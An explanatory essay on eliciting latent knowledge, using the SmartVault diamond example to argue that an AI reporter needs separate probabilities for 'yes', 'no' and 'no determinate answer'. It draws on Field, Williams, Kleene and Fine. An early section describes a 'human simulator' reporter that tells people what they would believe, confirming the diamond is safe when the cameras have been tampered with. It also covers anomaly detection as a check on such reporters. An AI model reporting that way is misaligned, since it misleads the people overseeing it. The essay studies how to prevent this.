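# How an AI reporter can signal that a question has no determinate answer

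## The AI reporter and two reasons it may not answer yes or no

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. The problem is how to train an AI model to tell people what it has worked out about the world, including things they could not check themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on it. The paper's approach adds a component to the model, the reporter, which answers questions in ordinary language.

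In a typical ELK question, the model has a yes-or-no answer that people lack. Sometimes, though, the question has an answer that the model lacks too. Other times nothing in the world makes "yes" or "no" correct, because the question applies a human concept to a case that the concept does not clearly cover. A person who gets neither a "yes" nor a "no" from a reporter needs to know which of these two situations she is in, because the sensible next step is different in each.

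### The vault, the predictor and two reporters

Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary security system called the SmartVault to explain the problem. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera, but she can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them for her. The AI's core is a predictor that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest.

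A video that shows the diamond in place doesn't guarantee that the diamond is safe. Some action sequences leave a fake on the pedestal or feed the camera a false picture, and the resulting videos get equally high ratings. Adding cameras helps for a while, but it leaves the owner in an arms race with her own security system. Yet the predictor could hardly predict what a hacked camera will show without representing the hack somewhere in its computation. In the ELK literature, a model "knows" a fact, roughly, if the fact helps produce its predictions. Christiano and colleagues don't define the term formally.

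The reporter reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The obvious way to train it is on situations that people fully understand, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and people can easily see any tampering. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when people can't follow what is happening.

That hope may fail, because two different reporters fit such training data equally well. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording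 what occupies it. A direct translator finds the diamond by looking through the predictor's variables, then picks the matching value of the human's variable. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a human who watched that video would believe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. When a plan makes the camera footage misleading, the direct translator outputs "no" and the human simulator outputs "yes". If the people who label the training data make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

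The direct translator can work only if the predictor's concepts can be translated into human ones. Christiano and colleagues call it an "ontology mismatch" when the predictor's basic categories differ from ours, as when people think in solid objects and the predictor thinks in atoms. They worry most about messier mismatches, where the predictor's categories are not just finer or coarser versions of human ones. They also admit in a footnote that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. This hardly matters when the diamond is on a pedestal or in a robber's bag, since any reasonable translation gives the same result, but it matters a good deal in physical situations that nobody had in mind when they learned the word "diamond".

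### Ignorance and indeterminacy

Ignorance here means that the question has an answer but the reporter lacks the information to give it. A direct translator can pass on only what the predictor has worked out, so if the predictor's probabilities are split between a theft and no theft, an honest reporter can only report that split. The owner's ignorance is no reason for the reporter to withhold an answer. If she is looking at a flawless fake and the predictor has detected the swap, the reporter should answer "no", and the whole purpose of ELK is to get that answer.

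A question is indeterminate when the facts and the question's meaning together do not settle its answer. This often happens in borderline cases, where a concept neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A man with thin hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting his hairs will not settle the matter. Words can also have more than one meaning. "The original diamond" might mean the same carbon atoms, or the same crystal even if it has changed slightly. Usually both meanings give the same answer, so nobody notices there are two.

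If the predictor knew where every atom had been at every moment, it would no longer be ignorant about the diamond, but any indeterminacy would remain. Epistemicist philosophers would object that even vague words have sharp boundaries, which nobody can discover, so a borderline case is a special kind of ignorance. But they would still have to grant that no physical measurement could remove this ignorance, which is what matters to the vault's owner.

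If the reporter signals that it is ignorant, the owner should seek evidence. She can open the vault, have a jeweller test the stone or install another sensor. If these cost too much, she can act on the odds, for example by insuring the diamond. If the reporter signals that the question is indeterminate, she should save her money and decide what she cares about. If she keeps the diamond for its resale value, a stone with the same structure may serve her just as well. If she keeps it because her grandmother wore it, she has to ask whether she is attached to the matter or to the object, and she may find that she never had a view on this.

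Confusing the two does harm. An owner wrongly told that there is no fact of the matter stops looking while a thief gets away, and one wrongly told that the answer is not known keeps paying for tests that cannot settle the question.

### Why the 2021 problem leaves border cases out

Christiano and colleagues deliberately exclude indeterminate questions. They pursue what they call narrow elicitation, which seeks answers to questions that already mean something to the human, in cases where the right answer would be plain to anyone who understood what was going on. A counterexample to a training method must meet the same standard. It must show that the model understands the question, for example because it can predict how people would answer many kinds of hypothetical questions about the terms. The model's answer must also be unambiguously wrong, which usually requires a concrete question and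 a central example of the concept involved. Finally, the model must know that its answer is wrong, as when it correctly predicts the visible consequences of a theft but denies that the theft happened.

An estimate of a quantity counts as wrong only if its error is large compared with the uncertainty about the quantity and, separately, with the ambiguity in its definition. Training applies the same tolerance, penalising an answer only when an alternative is clearly better.

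The restriction exists partly because the research is done as a game, in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. A dispute over whether a repaired ship is still the same ship would stall the game. It would also be unnecessary, because the simple methods analysed already failed on clear-cut cases such as a hidden swap. A method with no clear-cut failures would be great progress, even if people still argued about some of its answers.

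They also think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. On this view, people need AI to keep them safe and give them room to grow wiser, so that their later selves, rather than the AI, can settle hard questions about what is valuable. In any future that is going well, it is clear whether people are alive and healthy. If that becomes unclear, something has already gone wrong, so a borderline case could also serve as an alarm. Christiano and colleagues sketch how this might guide an AI's choices. A person uses the reporter to compare possible versions of herself a day from now, asking ordinary questions such as whether each has eaten, and picks the one she would most trust to make the next choice. That version picks a successor, and after many rounds the last version judges the AI's plans.

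The argument from method is hard to fault as a starting point. The argument from safety is a bet, as they acknowledge. They concede that narrow elicitation doesn't cover subtle manipulation, such as an advertisement engineered to shift someone's values over five years, and they offer a separate, unfinished plan for it. Another weakness is that the chain of delegates can easily produce border cases itself. Each step is small and acceptable, yet the person at the end may differ so much from the one at the start that "would I still trust her?" has no clear answer.

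Narrow elicitation is a standard for judging training methods, but in practice a reporter will receive indeterminate questions whether or not the standard covers them, and it has to output something. Under the narrow standard, "yes", "no" and "50%" are all acceptable answers to these questions because none is unambiguously wrong, and the owner cannot tell such a "yes" from one that is clearly correct. If the reporter could mark borderline cases, the system could choose only plans under which the diamond is clearly safe, and nobody would have to decide the unclear ones.

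### The chair, the strawberry and the slow theft

Another footnote in *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the border case closest to the vault story. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the real one is a central example of undetectable robbery. Someone replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years is a non-central example. The camera shows the same picture in both cases.

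Christiano and colleagues use a chair to work through the puzzle. Suppose an AI describes the world in terms of constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks it whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. The AI should output "yes", even if nothing in its own description stays the same from one minute to the next. In the human's picture, the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 because it is the same chair. Now suppose somebody swapped the chair for a lookalike at 7:05. It is then plainly false that the chair has simply been standing there, since it looks the same only because somebody picked a good match. If somebody instead replaced the chair piece by piece within that minute, it is less clear whether to call it the same chair, but it is just as false that nothing happened to it.

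So a question with no determinate answer can be closely related to one that has an answer. In the ship of Theseus puzzle, a ship's planks are replaced over the years. Christiano and colleagues say they do not much care whether it is still the same ship. They care about why it looks the same. It looks the same because the people who repair ships choose parts that resemble the old ones.

They treat the strawberry the same way. If an AI builds a strawberry on a plate from scratch, nobody should expect a correct answer to "Is that really a strawberry?", since it is unclear which patterns of atoms count. The owner of the plate can instead ask where it came from. If it came from a plant, she can ask where the plant came from, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. Unlike a strawberry from a field, the manufactured one has no such history.

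In one example, people rely on a mistaken concept. They believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI models viruses. When ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to confirm that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If a poisoner chose the victims from the guest list, the AI should not confirm it. But the researchers would not accept miasma as a counterexample to any training method, because the human concept is too vague to support unambiguous statements, and they consider what the AI ought to answer a philosophical question.

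Asking "Why does it look the same?" instead of "Is it the same?" later became a research programme. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from about a year later, starts from cases where the diamond appears on camera and really is there. Researchers would look for an explanation of why the predictor expects the picture to stay constant, for example that the cameras catch light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. They would then test whether the same explanation still applies to any new plan. The follow-up covers even a replica that is exact down to the position of each atom. Normally the arrangement lasts because it withstands small disturbances. With the replica, the normal explanation fails because somebody engineered an enormous disturbance to end in the same arrangement.

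The follow-up suggests that if the diamond keeps appearing for the normal reason, one may as well define what happened as "not stealing the diamond", and adds that the semantics do not ultimately matter. Experiments on language models have since begun. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, from 2025, describes detectors that use a model's internal features to flag inputs unlike those in training. The detectors told such inputs apart well on some tasks.

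This shift makes sense for catching thieves, and it handles the slow replacement of atoms better than any argument about identity, but it does not answer the owner's question. The Alignment Research Center points out that if nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever new defence that stops a robber may also register as an abnormal reason for the diamond to be on camera. The detector would then flag the plan even though the diamond is safe. The proposed repair, which looks for the common cause behind two sensors such as a camera and a pressure plate, was not being actively pursued when the follow-up appeared. An owner who must tell an insurer or a court whether the original diamond is still there also needs more than a report that the camera image has an unusual history.

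### Five cases for one question

The example question in this table is "Is the original diamond still in the vault?" In every row, the video looks the same and the reporter has access to whatever the predictor has worked out.

| Case | What the predictor has worked out | Does the question have an answer? | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody has touched the diamond. | Yes: it is there. | Nothing |
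| 2 | A thief quickly swapped it for a perfect fake. | Yes: it is gone. | Call the police |
| 3 | There is a 50% chance that a thief stole it, and otherwise nobody touched it. | Yes, but the predictor does not know which. | Seek evidence |
| 4 | Over many years, someone replaced its atoms one by one with other carbon atoms. | No: this is a borderline case. | Decide what she cares about |
| 5 | There is a 60% chance of case 4 and a 40% chance of case 1. | Only if case 1 is what happened. | Possibly both |

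A human simulator outputs "yes" in all five cases, because a person who watched the video would see nothing wrong. The interesting comparisons are between the outputs an honest reporter should give.

Case 2 is a hard but clear question. It has a determinate answer that is difficult to find or check. The owner might need a laboratory to confirm the fake, and the thief may have used a method she has never heard of, but the answer is still definite. She fully understands what "gone from the vault" means, and the predictor has that information. A reporter would fail at its one purpose if it treated the difficulty of case 2 like the vagueness of case 4.

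Case 3 is pure ignorance. An appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* shows how a direct translator would deal with it, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The objects that people recognise in the grid are particular patterns of cells. To find the probability that an object is at some place and time, the translator identifies the pattern for that object and adds up the predictor's probabilities for every history of the grid in which the pattern appears there. In the vault, the same procedure gives 0.5.

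That procedure assumes that each human word has a fixed pattern to look for, and this assumption fails in case 4. Even if the predictor is certain about every atom, leaving no uncertainty about events to report, the translator still cannot determine whether the stone on the pedestal matches "the original diamond".

Case 5 combines both conditions in one question. The predictor assigns a 60% probability to someone having replaced the diamond's atoms, in which case the question is indeterminate. If nobody did, the answer is "yes", so the predictor assigns no significant probability to a plain "no". What the owner should do first depends on how much time, effort or money each step takes. She could start by deciding whether a stone rebuilt atom by atom still counts as hers. If she decides that it does, the answer is "yes" either way and she doesn't need to investigate. If she decides that it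 does not, there is a 60% chance that the original is gone, and evidence becomes well worth gathering. She could also investigate first, and if she finds that nobody touched the diamond, she never has to decide about the atoms.

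## What a single probability leaves out

The usual way to report uncertainty is with a probability. If the owner asks whether the original diamond is still in the vault, the reporter could output 0.5. In case 3, where there is an even chance that a thief took it, that is the right number. But 0.5 also seems to fit case 4, where someone has replaced the atoms one by one over many years, if the stone is now about halfway between clearly being the original and clearly not being it.

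Yet the owner should seek evidence in case 3 and decide what she cares about in case 4. A good test would move the probability close to 0 or 1 in case 3, but in case 4 the probability would stay at 0.5 however many tests she ran. Probabilities are often explained as betting prices, so that 0.5 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the diamond is there. A test would show who had won that bet in case 3, but in case 4 the bettors could learn everything about the stone and still have no way to determine a winner.

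Training would not determine what the number means in case 4. In the procedure that Christiano and colleagues sketch, people ask the reporter only questions they think have an unambiguous answer. A reporter could answer all of these perfectly and still respond to borderline cases in any way.

### Confidence scores in language models

Language models show what goes wrong when one number has to cover several kinds of doubt. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 questions in three versions each. One version had a single correct answer. Another accepted any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third left out a detail, so that nobody could answer without asking what the question meant. They then tested sixteen methods on five models, with each method giving a single number for the model's confidence.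 Some methods used the probabilities the model gave to its own words, some used the agreement between repeated answers, some combined the two, and one asked the model how confident it was.

A useful confidence score should be low when the answer is bad. Goloburda and colleagues measured this by discarding the least confident answers first and tracking how much better the remaining ones were, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than discarding at random. On single-answer questions alone, the methods averaged between 0.448 and 0.644 across the models. All sixteen methods did worse when the researchers added either of the other versions of the questions. The best method fell from 0.644 to 0.427 when they added questions with a missing detail.

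The errors also ran in opposite directions. If a question has several good answers, the model spreads its probability over them, so each one looks doubtful even though all are correct. If a question is ambiguous, the model tends to pick one meaning and answer confidently, almost never asking for clarification. No rescaling of the probabilities could correct both errors at once. Combining uncertainty scores does not seem to be enough either. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a separate signal for ambiguity improved an error predictor that already received all the scores, and it helped most where the model was most confident.

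This evidence applies to the vault only by analogy. The ambiguous questions lacked a detail that the asker could have supplied, but the owner in case 4 may have nothing to add. Goloburda and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Still, the experiments show that a listener can infer little about the source of a doubt from its size.

### Splitting the difference

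A reporter that must output one number needs a convention for indeterminate statements. Philosophers disagree about what credence, or degree of belief from 0 to 1, a person should have in "Frida is tall" when Frida is a borderline case.

One natural answer is 0.5. In *Degree supervaluational logic*, Williams (2010) worked out a version based on precisifications, which are the admissible ways of making a vague or ambiguous question exact. For the vault, one precisification might treat the stone as the original only while it keeps at least half of its first atoms. Another might allow any number of new atoms, as long as the change was gradual. On this view, a person's credence in a statement she knows to be indeterminate should equal the proportion of precisifications on which it is true, which is about one half for a central borderline case.

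The view has some attractive features. As a man loses his hair, it seems right to become steadily more confident that he is bald, and the proportion of precisifications that count him as bald also rises. In the vault example, the number would fall gradually during the replacement, so the owner could tell from it how far the replacement had gone. The credences in a statement and its negation still sum to 1, as in ordinary probability.

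In case 5, with its 40% chance of an untouched diamond and 60% chance of slow replacement, the middling view gives the following if the rebuilt stone is a central borderline case:

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

In an earlier blog post, *Paracompleteness and credences in contradictions* (2008), Williams attacked a closely related view, on which borderline statements are half true and "A and B" is only as true as the less true of its two parts. If Jim is borderline bald, "Jim is bald and not bald" is then half true and deserves the same credence as "this fair coin will land heads". Most people would reject the contradiction outright, so this is hard to accept. Counting precisifications avoids the problem because a contradiction is false on every one of them.

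There may be infinitely many ways to make "the original diamond" exact. If so, the proportion of them that make a claim true is undefined until someone decides how much weight each one gets. Williams is agnostic about whether any weighting is privileged. A reporter that outputs 0.5 in case 4 could have output 0.3 with a different weighting, even though the facts about the diamond were the same.

### Giving neither answer any credence

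Hartry Field argued that the two credences need not sum to 1. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, models a person whose credence in a statement is the probability that it is determinately true. The construction starts with ordinary probabilities for three possibilities: that the statement is determinately true, that it is determinately false, and that it is neither. These sum to 1. Only the probability of "determinately true" counts as belief in the statement, and only the probability of "determinately false" counts as belief in its negation. So:

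credence in "yes" + credence in "no" = 1 − probability that there is no determinate answer

In case 3 this changes nothing, and both credences are 0.5. In case 4 both are 0. Field keeps classical logic, so the person is still certain that the diamond is there or not there, even though her credence in each half of that statement is 0.

The motivation is the difference between a fact that nobody can check and a question with no fact behind it. Suppose physics prevents us from ever learning certain details of the inside of a black hole. Most people would still say there is a fact about those details. Now suppose we know all about Joe's finances, and he is a borderline case of being rich. Epistemicists think there is a hidden fact about whether he is rich, and Field finds this "beyond belief". In his model, regarding a question as indeterminate is the same as withholding credence from both answers.

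Withholding credence also changes what people do. The standard axioms of set theory leave open how many real numbers there are. A mathematician whose credences in an answer and its negation sum to 1 will wonder which is right and look for evidence. One who thinks the question is indeterminate will consider talk of evidence misguided and regard each possibility as worth developing.

In case 5 the zero-credence view gives 0.4 to "yes" and 0 to "no". The missing 0.6 is the probability that the question has no determinate answer.

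An argument in *Indeterminacy and Triviality* (Santorio and Williams 2022) gives this view unexpected support. It starts from a principle called Certainty, that anyone who is certain of a statement should also be certain that it is determinate. Suppose the reporter in case 5 became certain that the original diamond is in the vault and learned nothing else. By Certainty, it would also have to be certain that the diamond is determinately there, so its credence in "determinately there" given "there" is 1. But if one statement is certain given another, it must be at least as credible as the other. The reporter's credence in "there" therefore cannot exceed its credence in "determinately there", which is 0.4. In case 4 the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 0.

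This rules out the middling view's 0.7, unless its defenders give up one of the premises. By the usual rule for updating on evidence, learning "the original is there" would raise the probability that nobody touched the diamond from 0.4 to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Certainty requires it to rise to 1. Defenders could respond that nobody ever learns a vague statement on its own, only the exact facts beneath it. That may suit the reporter, which gets its information from the predictor's picture of the atoms, but it suits the owner less well, because she learns about her diamond from sentences that contain the vague phrase.

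Santorio and Williams find the zero-credence view so implausible that they treat their argument for it as a puzzle, not as proof. Many philosophers think that the future is open, and that a statement such as "I will catch the train this afternoon" is now indeterminate, but nobody should give it a credence of 0 for that reason. This objection applies to the vault because the predictor's job is to forecast. If the future is open, a zero-credence reporter would have to give 0 both to "the diamond will be there tomorrow" and to its negation, however good the locks are. A reporter's designers could avoid this by applying the zero-credence rule only to vague or ambiguous concepts. Santorio and Williams leave room for treating kinds of indeterminacy differently, but the designers would have to say which kinds the rule covers.

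### A separate number for each meaning

Both of these views pick one credence for each statement. In *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, Williams (2011) instead defended the view that the right credence is itself indeterminate. In his example, a bag contains a coloured patch that has a 0.5 chance of being clearly red and a 0.5 chance of being a shade on the border of red. If "red" is made precise so that it includes the border shade, the patch is red either way, so the right credence that it is red is 1. If "red" is made precise so that it excludes the border shade, the right credence is 0.5. A compromise of 0.75 is wrong in both cases, so it is definitely wrong.

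Case 5 has the same structure. If a stone rebuilt atom by atom is still the original, the original diamond is there whatever happened, and the right probability is 1.0. If it is not, the right probability is 0.4. The middling view's 0.7 is wrong on both meanings. Suppose a collector would pay $10,000 for the original and nothing for any other stone, and is willing to gamble at fair odds. He should offer $10,000 on the first meaning of "original" and $4,000 on the second, so $7,000 is the wrong price on either.

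A compromise is often the best response to ignorance, which Williams illustrates with a well-known puzzle. Ten miners are all in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and a flood is coming. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one kills everyone, and if neither is blocked, one miner dies. Doing nothing is second best wherever the miners are, yet it is plainly the responsible choice. Williams argues that under indeterminacy, by contrast, an option that is wrong on every precisification is simply wrong.

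Williams considers a patient on life support who is on the border between life and death. The best equipment is so expensive that using it makes sense only if the doctors are highly confident that it will make a difference, and there is a cheaper, less effective alternative. If the doctors merely don't know whether the patient is alive, they should use the cheaper equipment. Williams concludes that if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, they should use either the best equipment or none. This is hard to accept, especially for someone who thinks that a borderline life has some intermediate moral weight. But it shows that the difference between ignorance and indeterminacy can change which option is best, even when the listener can't gather more evidence.

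Williams also admits that his approach gives terrible advice if the future is indeterminate. If the miners will enter a shaft in half an hour, and it is indeterminate which one they will choose, his approach rules out doing nothing. He takes this as a reason not to treat the future as indeterminate, so his view and the zero-credence view both have problems with forecasts.

When someone has to act on an indeterminate question, Williams allows her to settle on either answer. In one of his examples, George is certain that the patch in the bag is red but gives only a 0.5 probability to its being clearly red, which violates the Certainty principle. Santorio and Williams consider rejecting that principle to resolve their puzzle, but do not endorse doing so. Without it, a person could know that a question is indeterminate and still fully believe "yes". But someone who was fully confident that Frida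 is tall would presumably accept a bet on it at almost any odds, and it would be strange to do that while doubting that she is determinately tall. Weaker versions of Certainty, which require only near-certainty or allow a looser kind of determinacy, lead to conclusions that are almost as unwelcome.

If it is possible to believe an indeterminate claim, the predictor's knowledge in case 5 does not fix a probability. A reporter inclined to regard the rebuilt stone as the original would output 1.0, and one inclined not to would output 0.4.

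### What the owner hears

The table gives the probability of "yes" that a reporter would output in each of the five cases. The last two columns show the probabilities under two ways of making the question precise, one that counts a rebuilt stone as the original and one that does not.

| Case | Zero-credence view | Middling view | Rebuilt stone counts | Rebuilt stone does not count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
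| 1. Untouched | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2. Quick swap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Even chance of theft | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4. Slow replacement | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5. 60% case 4, 40% case 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The conventions agree about cases 1 to 3, where the question has an answer. In case 4, each convention gives a number that already means something else. A zero-credence reporter gives the same output as for a quick theft, so the owner calls the police. A middling reporter gives the same output as for an even chance of theft, so she pays for tests. A reporter that counts the rebuilt stone as the original gives the same output as for an untouched diamond, so she does nothing. She wouldn't learn from any of these reporters that she has something to decide.

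Even an owner who knows which convention her reporter follows may not be able to tell what its number means. If the reporter follows the middling view and outputs 0.7, she could be in case 5, or she could be facing a 70% chance that the diamond is safe and a 30% chance that a thief has it. Two conventions can also produce the same number for different reasons. In case 5, the reporter outputs 0.4 both on the zero-credence view and on the precisification that excludes rebuilt stones. On that precisification, the other 0.6 is the probability that the original is gone, but on the zero-credence view, none of it is.

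### What a replacement has to carry

Field's model suggests a better output, because it starts from exactly the quantities that the owner needs. Any replacement for the single number should carry the following:

- the probability that the answer is "yes";
- the probability that the answer is "no";
- the probability that the question has no determinate answer;
- if possible, the reason why it has none.

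The three probabilities, for yes, no and no determinate answer, are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in case 3, 0, 0 and 1 in case 4, and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 in case 5. People who disagree about credence can all use them. In case 5, a follower of Field reads off 0.4. Someone who prefers the middling view adds half of the 0.6 to get 0.7, and someone who counts the rebuilt stone as the original adds all of it to get 1.0. None of them can recover the three probabilities from their own number. Even an epistemicist could use the format if she read "no determinate answer" as "no evidence about the stone could settle this".

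A reporter could calculate these probabilities by extending the direct translator's sum from the Game of Life. It would add up the probabilities of the histories in which the concept clearly applies, do the same for those in which it clearly doesn't, and count the remaining probability as that of there being no answer. To do this, it would have to recognise when it becomes unclear whether a human concept applies, as well as recognising the concept's central examples.

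Field mentions a more compact option, an interval from the credence in "yes" to 1 minus the credence in "no". Case 3 becomes 0.5 to 0.5, case 4 becomes 0 to 1, and case 5 becomes 0.4 to 1. The format keeps the information, but listeners could easily misread it. Santorio and Williams point out that 0 to 1 can mean either the lowest possible confidence or agnosticism. Some theorists also use sets of probabilities, which give similar ranges, to represent ignorance too deep for an exact number. An owner who read 0 to 1 that way would start collecting evidence, so the probability that there is no answer needs its own label.

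Some existing methods already elicit an extra number. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) reproduces a prompt that gives a language model a question and requests only the probability that the question is ambiguous, for instance because it is unclear which person or event it refers to. This is close to what the owner needs, but that probability depends only on the question's wording. "Is the original diamond still in the vault?" is worded the same way in all five cases and lacks an answer only if someone has replaced the atoms, so the probability of no answer has to depend on what the predictor has worked out about the world.

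Three probabilities are still a simplification, because "borderline" is itself vague. After a thief has replaced a thousand atoms, the diamond is clearly the original, and after he has replaced nearly all of them it is a borderline case, but no particular atom marks the change. Field allows that it can be indeterminate whether a case is borderline. If his rule also applies to "borderline", the credences in the three possibilities can sum to less than 1. A practical reporter would probably have to draw a rough line and accept some arbitrary results near it.

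Knowing why a question is indeterminate helps the owner understand what kind of decision she faces. One of Field's examples illustrates this. Before Newton, people did not distinguish weight from mass, and on the Earth's surface they rarely needed to. An object on the moon could have more mass than an object on Earth but weigh less. Field concludes that there is no determinate fact about whether it is "heavier" in the pre-Newtonian sense. Someone from that time who heard only that the question had no answer would be baffled. If she also heard that "heavier" could mean harder to lift or harder to set moving, and that the object on the moon is harder to set moving but easier to lift, she could say which one she had wanted to know about.

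## Answers with a third value

The most direct way for a reporter to signal indeterminacy is to have a third output, "indeterminate", beside "yes" and "no". In the single-answer form, the reporter picks one of the three. In the three-probability form, it gives a probability for each. In case 5, for example, where the diamond is either untouched or slowly rebuilt, it could give 0.4 for "yes", 0 for "no" and 0.6 for "indeterminate".

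The single-answer form handles cases 1, 2 and 4 well. It outputs "yes" for the untouched diamond, "no" for the quick swap and "indeterminate" for the slow replacement. It has no good output for case 3, where there is an even chance that a thief took the stone, because "yes" or "no" would be a guess and "indeterminate" would be false. In case 5 the most probable of the three answers is "indeterminate", so the owner gets the same output as in case 4 and is not told that there is a good chance nothing happened.

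### What the third value means

Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry (2014), in *Borderline vs. unknown*, use a table about four men to separate two readings of a third value. Paul is borderline tall, and nobody knows whether George is single. A logician who writes ½ for any statement that is neither clearly true nor clearly false would give ½ to both "Paul is tall" and "George is single". But the ½ for Paul is complete information, since someone could measure him to the millimetre and still write ½. The ½ for George marks missing information, and checking the marriage register would replace it with 1 or 0.

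The logician Stephen Kleene, who devised the best-known truth tables for three values, meant the third value to represent the unknown, and databases use a similar "null" value for missing entries. Other researchers later applied the same tables to vague words. *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* attributes a good deal of trouble to confusing truth values with states of information in this way. Logics with more than three levels have the same difficulty with their middle level, and *If I don't know, should I infer?* (2017) studies one that adds a value outside the scale for ignorance.

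The reporter has to use "indeterminate" to mean only that the question has no determinate answer. It can express ignorance by spreading probability over the three answers, which requires reporting a probability for each instead of a single answer.

### Compound questions

An owner will often ask about several things at once, such as whether the original diamond is in the vault and the alarm is on. Kleene's "strong" tables give the value of the combined statement from the values of its parts.

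| A | not A |
|---|---|
| yes | no |
| indeterminate | indeterminate |
| no | yes |

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | indeterminate | indeterminate | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| indeterminate | no | no | indeterminate |
| no | no | no | no |

The order of A and B makes no difference. If "yes" is 1, "indeterminate" is ½ and "no" is 0, then "not" subtracts the value from 1, "and" takes the lower of the two values and "or" takes the higher. The tables give sensible results when one part settles the answer. For example, if the alarm is off, the answer to the owner's question is "no", whatever the status of the diamond.

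Kleene's rules give the wrong results in case 4, where "the diamond is the original" and "the diamond is not the original" both have the value ½. An "or" statement takes the higher of its parts' values, so "the diamond is the original or it is not" is indeterminate, although it sounds trivially true. An "and" statement takes the lower, so "it is the original and it is not" is also indeterminate, although it sounds plainly false. Ciucci and colleagues note that Kleene's logic has no tautologies at all, because any statement has the value ½ if all its basic parts do.

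This can cost the owner money. Suppose her insurance pays if the original diamond is gone, and also if the original is there but someone has altered it. In case 4 someone has certainly altered the stone in the vault, so the insurer owes her a payment whether or not that stone still counts as the original. But a reporter that works through the tables will say it is indeterminate whether her insurance pays. "The original is gone" is indeterminate. "The original is there and someone has altered it" joins an indeterminate statement to a true one, so it is indeterminate too, and so is the statement that joins both with "or". The owner would then try to decide what she means by "original", though the answer to her question is "yes" either way.

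No three-valued truth table for "and" gives the right result for every borderline statement. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indeterminate, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, since nothing can be both. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is indeterminate, because it only repeats an indeterminate statement. In both sentences "and" joins two indeterminate parts, but a truth table allows only one result for that combination. Fine calls such logical ties between borderline statements "penumbral connections". His argument also covers schemes with any finite number of values, and schemes with infinitely many if they make every conjunction of indeterminate statements indeterminate.

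A slow thief could produce a penumbral connection in the vault if he kept the atoms he removed and assembled them into a second stone in his workshop. There is some reason to call either stone the original, so each may be a borderline case. But the owner only ever had one diamond, so the answer to "Are both stones the original?" is clearly "no", whereas Kleene's tables give "indeterminate". Fine has a similar example in which several pretenders to a throne are each a borderline case of a rightful monarch, but it is false that they all are.

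Some philosophers would accept half of this result. Field kept classical logic in his 2000 model, but in *No fact of the matter* (2003) he argued that anyone who thinks some questions lack an answer should reject the law of excluded middle, which holds that "A or not A" is always true. On that view, a reporter in case 4 should not output "yes" when the owner asks whether the diamond is the original or not. The other half, concerning the contradiction, is harder to defend. *Paracompleteness and credences in contradictions* points out that someone who gives up excluded middle can still reject "A and not A" completely.

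Evaluating the whole statement under each precisification avoids the defect. Lawry (2015), in *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines*, proved that Kleene's tables agree with a simple logic of this kind on a large class of statements. A statement is in this class if, once it is rewritten so that every "not" applies to a single basic claim, no basic claim appears both with and without "not". The question about the diamond and the alarm belongs to this class, but the insurance question does not. The proof doesn't help with "pink and red", where the conflict lies in the meanings of two different words.

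The three-probability form has a milder version of the defect. Lawry applies the tables within each possible state of affairs, then adds up the probabilities of the states that give the same result. In case 3 the diamond is either determinately there or determinately gone, so "it is there or it is not" gets "yes" with probability 1, as it should. In case 5 "it is the original or it is not" gets 0.4 for "yes" and 0.6 for "indeterminate". The contradiction "it is the original and it is not" gets 0 for "yes", 0.4 for "no" and 0.6 for "indeterminate". Kleene's tables never make a contradiction true, so a contradiction always gets 0 for "yes". An owner who acts only on the probability of "yes" will therefore never bet on a contradiction, though she may turn down a safe bet on a truism.

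The order of the steps matters because the final probabilities of two statements don't determine the probability that at least one is true. If each statement has a probability of 0.5, the result is 1 when one is the negation of the other, but 0.75 when they concern two unrelated coin tosses.

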